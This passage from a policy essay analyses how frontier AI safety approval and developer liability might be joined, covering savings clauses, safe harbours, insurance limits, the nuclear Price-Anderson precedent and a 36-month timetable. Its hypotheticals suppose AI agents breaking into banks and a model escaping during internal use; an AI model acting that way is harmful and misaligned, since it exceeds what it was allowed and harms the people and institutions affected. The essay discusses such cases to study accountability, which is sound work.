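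A joint statute may also be harder to pass. If 55 members of a 100-member legislature support safety approval and 55 support new liability rules, as few as ten may support both. The package then passes only if enough of the other members accept the part they dislike to get the part they want. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three state bills that focused on transparency, partly because of the fight over California's SB 1047, and left out developer liability. West Germany did pass a joint reform of its medicines law, but not until 15 years after thalidomide left the market.

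Separate bills with matching clauses would avoid much of this problem. Lori Trahan's two bills could pass in either order if FRONTIER preserved claims under any later liability statute and the CLAIM Act specified how courts should treat any official approval Congress might later require.

The most serious objection is that developers might accept weak oversight in exchange for broad protection from lawsuits or state law. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 resembled this trade in some ways. According to Hashim, evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has since said that its preemption language was "not precise enough"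 and that it will revise it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Great American AI Act. He considers it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because it overrides so many state laws.

Keeping liability out of an approval bill wouldn't prevent such a bargain, because negotiators can add a liability shield to any approval bill. People who want victims to keep their claims are more likely to notice one if liability is already part of the negotiation.

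### Writing the joining clauses

A joint statute needs a liability rule that courts can apply, rather than a general principle. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for supporting liability for severe harms without giving courts a workable standard. Legislators then have to connect the liability rule to approval.

The simplest way to join the two is a savings clause, which keeps compensation available while the agency is still gaining experience. But the savings clauses in the drug and vehicle statutes didn't protect the claims of Gladys Mensing or Alexis Geier, because the Supreme Court found that the claims conflicted with federal rules. A safer clause would mention damages explicitly and state that no agency approval or rule displaces them. This would burden developers, who might face different verdicts in different states over the same approved model.

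A new liability statute needs a savings clause too, or it may accidentally weaken existing rights, as Rhode Island's 2026 bill would have done. The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) avoids this by adding strict liability without displacing negligence.

If claims survive approval, lawmakers must decide how much the approval should count in court. If it is treated as evidence of care, a jury can give a thorough review more weight than a quick one. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill takes a similar approach to defects, with courts considering the adequacy of the developer's testing before release, along with its control mechanisms and security protocols. The drawback of treating approval as evidence is that a developer can't know in advance how much weight its approval will carry.

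A partial defence gives the developer more certainty. Approval might rule out punitive damages, for example, but still leave the developer to compensate the victims. A full defence makes sense only if the agency is good at judging the risk that led to the harm and has examined it. Legislators could limit the defence to matters the agency decided. If officials considered making AI agents ask for human permission before every bank transfer and chose not to, a jury couldn't find the developer careless for leaving out that safeguard. A claim about a weakness the agency never considered could still go ahead.

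A developer that hid test results should lose any of these protections, but the wording of that exception matters. Michigan's old drug shield had such an exception, but in 2004 a federal appeals court held that patients could use it only if the FDA itself had found the fraud. A federal AI statute could let courts decide whether a developer hid results. It could also end the protection whenever a developer knowingly withheld a result it had to report, so that nobody would have to guess what the agency would have done with it. Limiting the rule to knowing omissions would protect a developer that accidentally left out one file among thousands.

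Models already on the market need separate treatment. A developer can still change a model that runs on its own computers, so there is a good case for applying the new liability rule to it at once and setting a deadline for approval. Without a deadline, existing models could stay exempt from approval for decades, as pacemakers did. If the developer has already published a model's weights, neither approval nor new liability can change that decision, although liability could still compensate victims. For weights published in future, the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would make the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, even if someone else had modified the model.

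Different parts of a statute can take effect at different times, as in Illinois's SB 315, the first state AI law to require independent audits. It takes effect in two waves, with most provisions starting on January 1, 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Approval is harder to schedule because a fixed date may arrive before the agency is ready, but if approval starts only when officials declare themselves ready, it may never start. A statute could set a final date after which nobody may release a new frontier model without approval, and let the agency start before then if it is ready. Developers would then have a strong reason to support the agency's budget.

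A liability shield should also have an expiry date, so that companies have to show it is still worth keeping, rather than victims having to persuade the legislature to remove it.

### Safe harbours for certified developers

Ball would protect developers from some lawsuits if they joined a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license private certifiers. A developer could choose a certifier, meet its safety and security standards and undergo an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier revoked the protection for non-compliance.

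Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a criminal defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also worries that foreseeability, which normally limits a careless company's liability, would hardly limit an AI developer's, because intelligence plays a part in everything people do. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company can't do much about what callers say, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse requests for phishing emails and monitor how customers use it.

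He also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the vaccine compensation program. But this is a better argument for a compensation fund than for immunity. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) separates three options: ordinary tort liability (the stick), immunity in exchange for measures such as audits (the carrot), and compensation without proof of fault (the net). Ball offers immunity without no-fault compensation, so someone harmed by a criminal's misuse of a certified model might have nobody to sue but the criminal.

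The bank might still have a claim under Ball's scheme, because the shopkeeper only asked the agent to make money. Hugging Face could sue too, since Ball would keep developers liable when a model escapes during internal use. But the statute would have to define "misuse", because a developer might argue that the term covers leaving an agent unsupervised.

Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked a certifier's licence, all of its clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This is meant to discourage developers from choosing lenient certifiers. But there are only about five frontier developers, and if four of them used the same certifier, officials might hesitate to remove protection from most of the industry at once.

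Ball suggests the shield could be limited to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Developers would then remain exposed to larger claims, including the $5 billion harm in the earlier example, though perhaps with a presumption that they took care. But this would remove liability for smaller incidents, where it works best.

California considered a broader liability shield. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it, the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the victim could have recovered damages only if the misconduct was intentional.

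The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the danger with the example of a company that notices serious problems in a certified driving system but uses it anyway. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Companies would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might help to prove intent.

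Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill, and legislators gradually removed the shield. By May 2025 certification created only a presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In January 2026 the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no protection among the bill's provisions. Newsom signed the final version that September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier.

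TechNet, which had opposed the original bill, complained that the January version "lacks clear incentives". A good audit gives a developer useful evidence, but that is a much smaller reward than immunity. A voluntary scheme may need a large reward to attract developers, but they have to apply for mandatory approval anyway, so the case for attaching a liability shield to it is weaker.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would have asked even less of developers. VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a transparency mandate. It would have protected developers when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, used their tools to serve clients. The bill would not have required anyone to find the model safe, but according to congress.wiki (2025), the developer would have had to publish documents about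 it and explain its limits to those professionals.

Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that conditional shields would "ossify" safety practice, because developers would have less reason to do more than the shield required. Suppose an approved model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and the developer could halve that risk with a $20 million safeguard. Under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected damages by $50 million, so the developer would buy it. Under a full compliance defence, the safeguard would save the developer nothing. If approval instead halved the damages owed, the safeguard would save $25 million, and the developer would still buy it.

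The agency could require the safeguard later, but it would first have to find out about the safeguard. A developer with a full defence has little reason to mention it, since the agency might respond with an expensive new requirement.

### Harms too large for the developer to pay

In the earlier example, a developer with $50 billion would spend $2 billion on a precaution against a $500 billion disaster only if it had another $200 billion of insurance. Britain requires insurance for automated vehicles and makes the insurer pay victims first, but a car crash costs far less than an AI disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers typically insist on a cap and may be unable to insure such uncertain and catastrophic risks at all. If the developer could buy only $10 billion of cover, the precaution would cut its and its insurer's combined expected losses by $480 million, about a quarter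 of the precaution's cost.

Insurers also prefer risks that don't all lead to claims at once. Drivers mostly crash independently of each other, but one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* lists such correlated shocks among the problems that compulsory cover would leave unsolved. It still argues that insurance would improve the incentives of thinly capitalised developers, partly because insurers can price by risk and inspect their clients. That argument seems right for harms of a few billion dollars.

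Strict liability alone can't deter harms too large for the developer to pay for. Weil has therefore also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers would pay for the risk of a disaster while they still had the money.

The developer could pay only $50 billion of the $500 billion in harm from the disaster, so with a 1% chance of disaster, its expected damages are $4.5 billion less than the expected harm. Suppose the same weakness also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident with $10 million of damage. Adding $22.5 billion to the award for the minor accident would make up the shortfall. If the $2 billion precaution cut both risks by four-fifths, it would save the developer about $4 billion in expected payments, so the developer would take it.

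The calculation works only if warnings are much more common than disasters. If the chance of a minor accident were 5%, the extra award would have to be $90 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An extra award of $22.5 billion would be 2,250 times the $10 million in compensation.

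A true near miss may give nobody a claim, but a legislature could have the agency charge the developer a fee for it. The fee would discourage developers from reporting near misses, so it would have to be far higher for an incident the developer concealed than for one it reported promptly.

The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies under federal licences in 1954. Three years later, a government study estimated that a severe reactor accident might cause up to $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. Companies told Congress they would have to withdraw unless it limited their liability, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

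Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators of large reactors had to buy all the private insurance they could get, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, 8% of the highest damage estimate. So nuclear licensing came before the special liability law, and Congress passed that law largely so that companies would use the licences.

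Congress intended the arrangement to last ten years but kept renewing it, most recently in 2024, when it moved the expiry date to 2065. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee that a shield will end, although each renewal gave Congress a chance to improve the terms. In 1975, for example, it began replacing the government's money with contributions from the industry. If the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds its insurance, the operators of all the others must help to pay. Insurance and these contributions now provide roughly $16 billion.

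Five frontier developers would have to contribute $100 billion each to cover a $500 billion disaster, so a similar fund could probably pay only part of the cost. But it would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety. Ball warns that antitrust law might prevent them from sharing safety information directly, so they would probably need the agency or another neutral body to pass it between them.

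The case for capping liability is weaker for AI developers than it was for the nuclear industry. Frontier developers are raising enormous sums without a cap, so Congress doesn't need to offer one to get them to build. A cap would also weaken their incentive to be careful, so safety would depend more on the approval agency when it had the least experience.

### A timetable over 36 months

A hypothetical statute could combine liability with safety approval. It would make developers strictly liable, including for financial losses, when their AI agents do something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. Approval would not reduce compensation, but a developer could use it as evidence against punitive damages unless the developer had knowingly withheld test results.

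| Month | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Liability, incident reporting, a duty to keep test records, and power to stop a model in an emergency |
| 12 | The agency publishes its requirements and accepts applications |
| 18 | New frontier models need approval before release |
| 24 | Models already on the market need approval to stay there |
| 36 | A public review considers whether approval should become a stronger defence |

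In month 6, an AI agent that no agency has examined breaks into a bank, which loses $3 million. The bank recovers the full amount by proving that the agent did it, and doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer also has to report the attack. If officials think the agent is about to attack other banks, they can order the developer to shut it down.

The statute offers much less protection against a $500 billion disaster in month 6. A developer with $50 billion couldn't cover the damages, and the emergency power helps only if officials see the danger in time. They would be more likely to see it if CAISI tested new models from month 0.

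In month 30, another developer's agent breaks into a second bank. The agency had approved this agent in month 20, but the agency's tests missed the weakness. The bank still recovers its $3 million. The developer can show the jury the approval to argue against punitive damages, unless the developer's own tests had revealed the weakness and it kept the results from the agency. Either way, the agency has a reason to review the approval and improve its tests.

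Suppose negotiators add a clause that bars suits against any developer "in compliance with this Act", starting in month 0. In month 6 there are no safety requirements yet, so a developer complies if it keeps its records and reports its incidents. The first bank recovers nothing, even though no official has examined the agent. It is worse off than under today's law, which would at least let it sue for negligence. The second bank also recovers nothing, but the agency had tested the agent that attacked it.

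The early shield would also make developers less careful. In the earlier example of a $5 billion harm, liability could lead a developer to take a precaution with a net value of $0.3 billion per release. At four releases a year, losing that precaution for 18 months would cost society $1.8 billion, and each further month without approval would cost another $100 million. Developers would also benefit if Congress underfunded the agency, because they would have immunity without needing approval. If each model's protection began only when the agency approved that model, any delay at the agency would also delay developers' protection.
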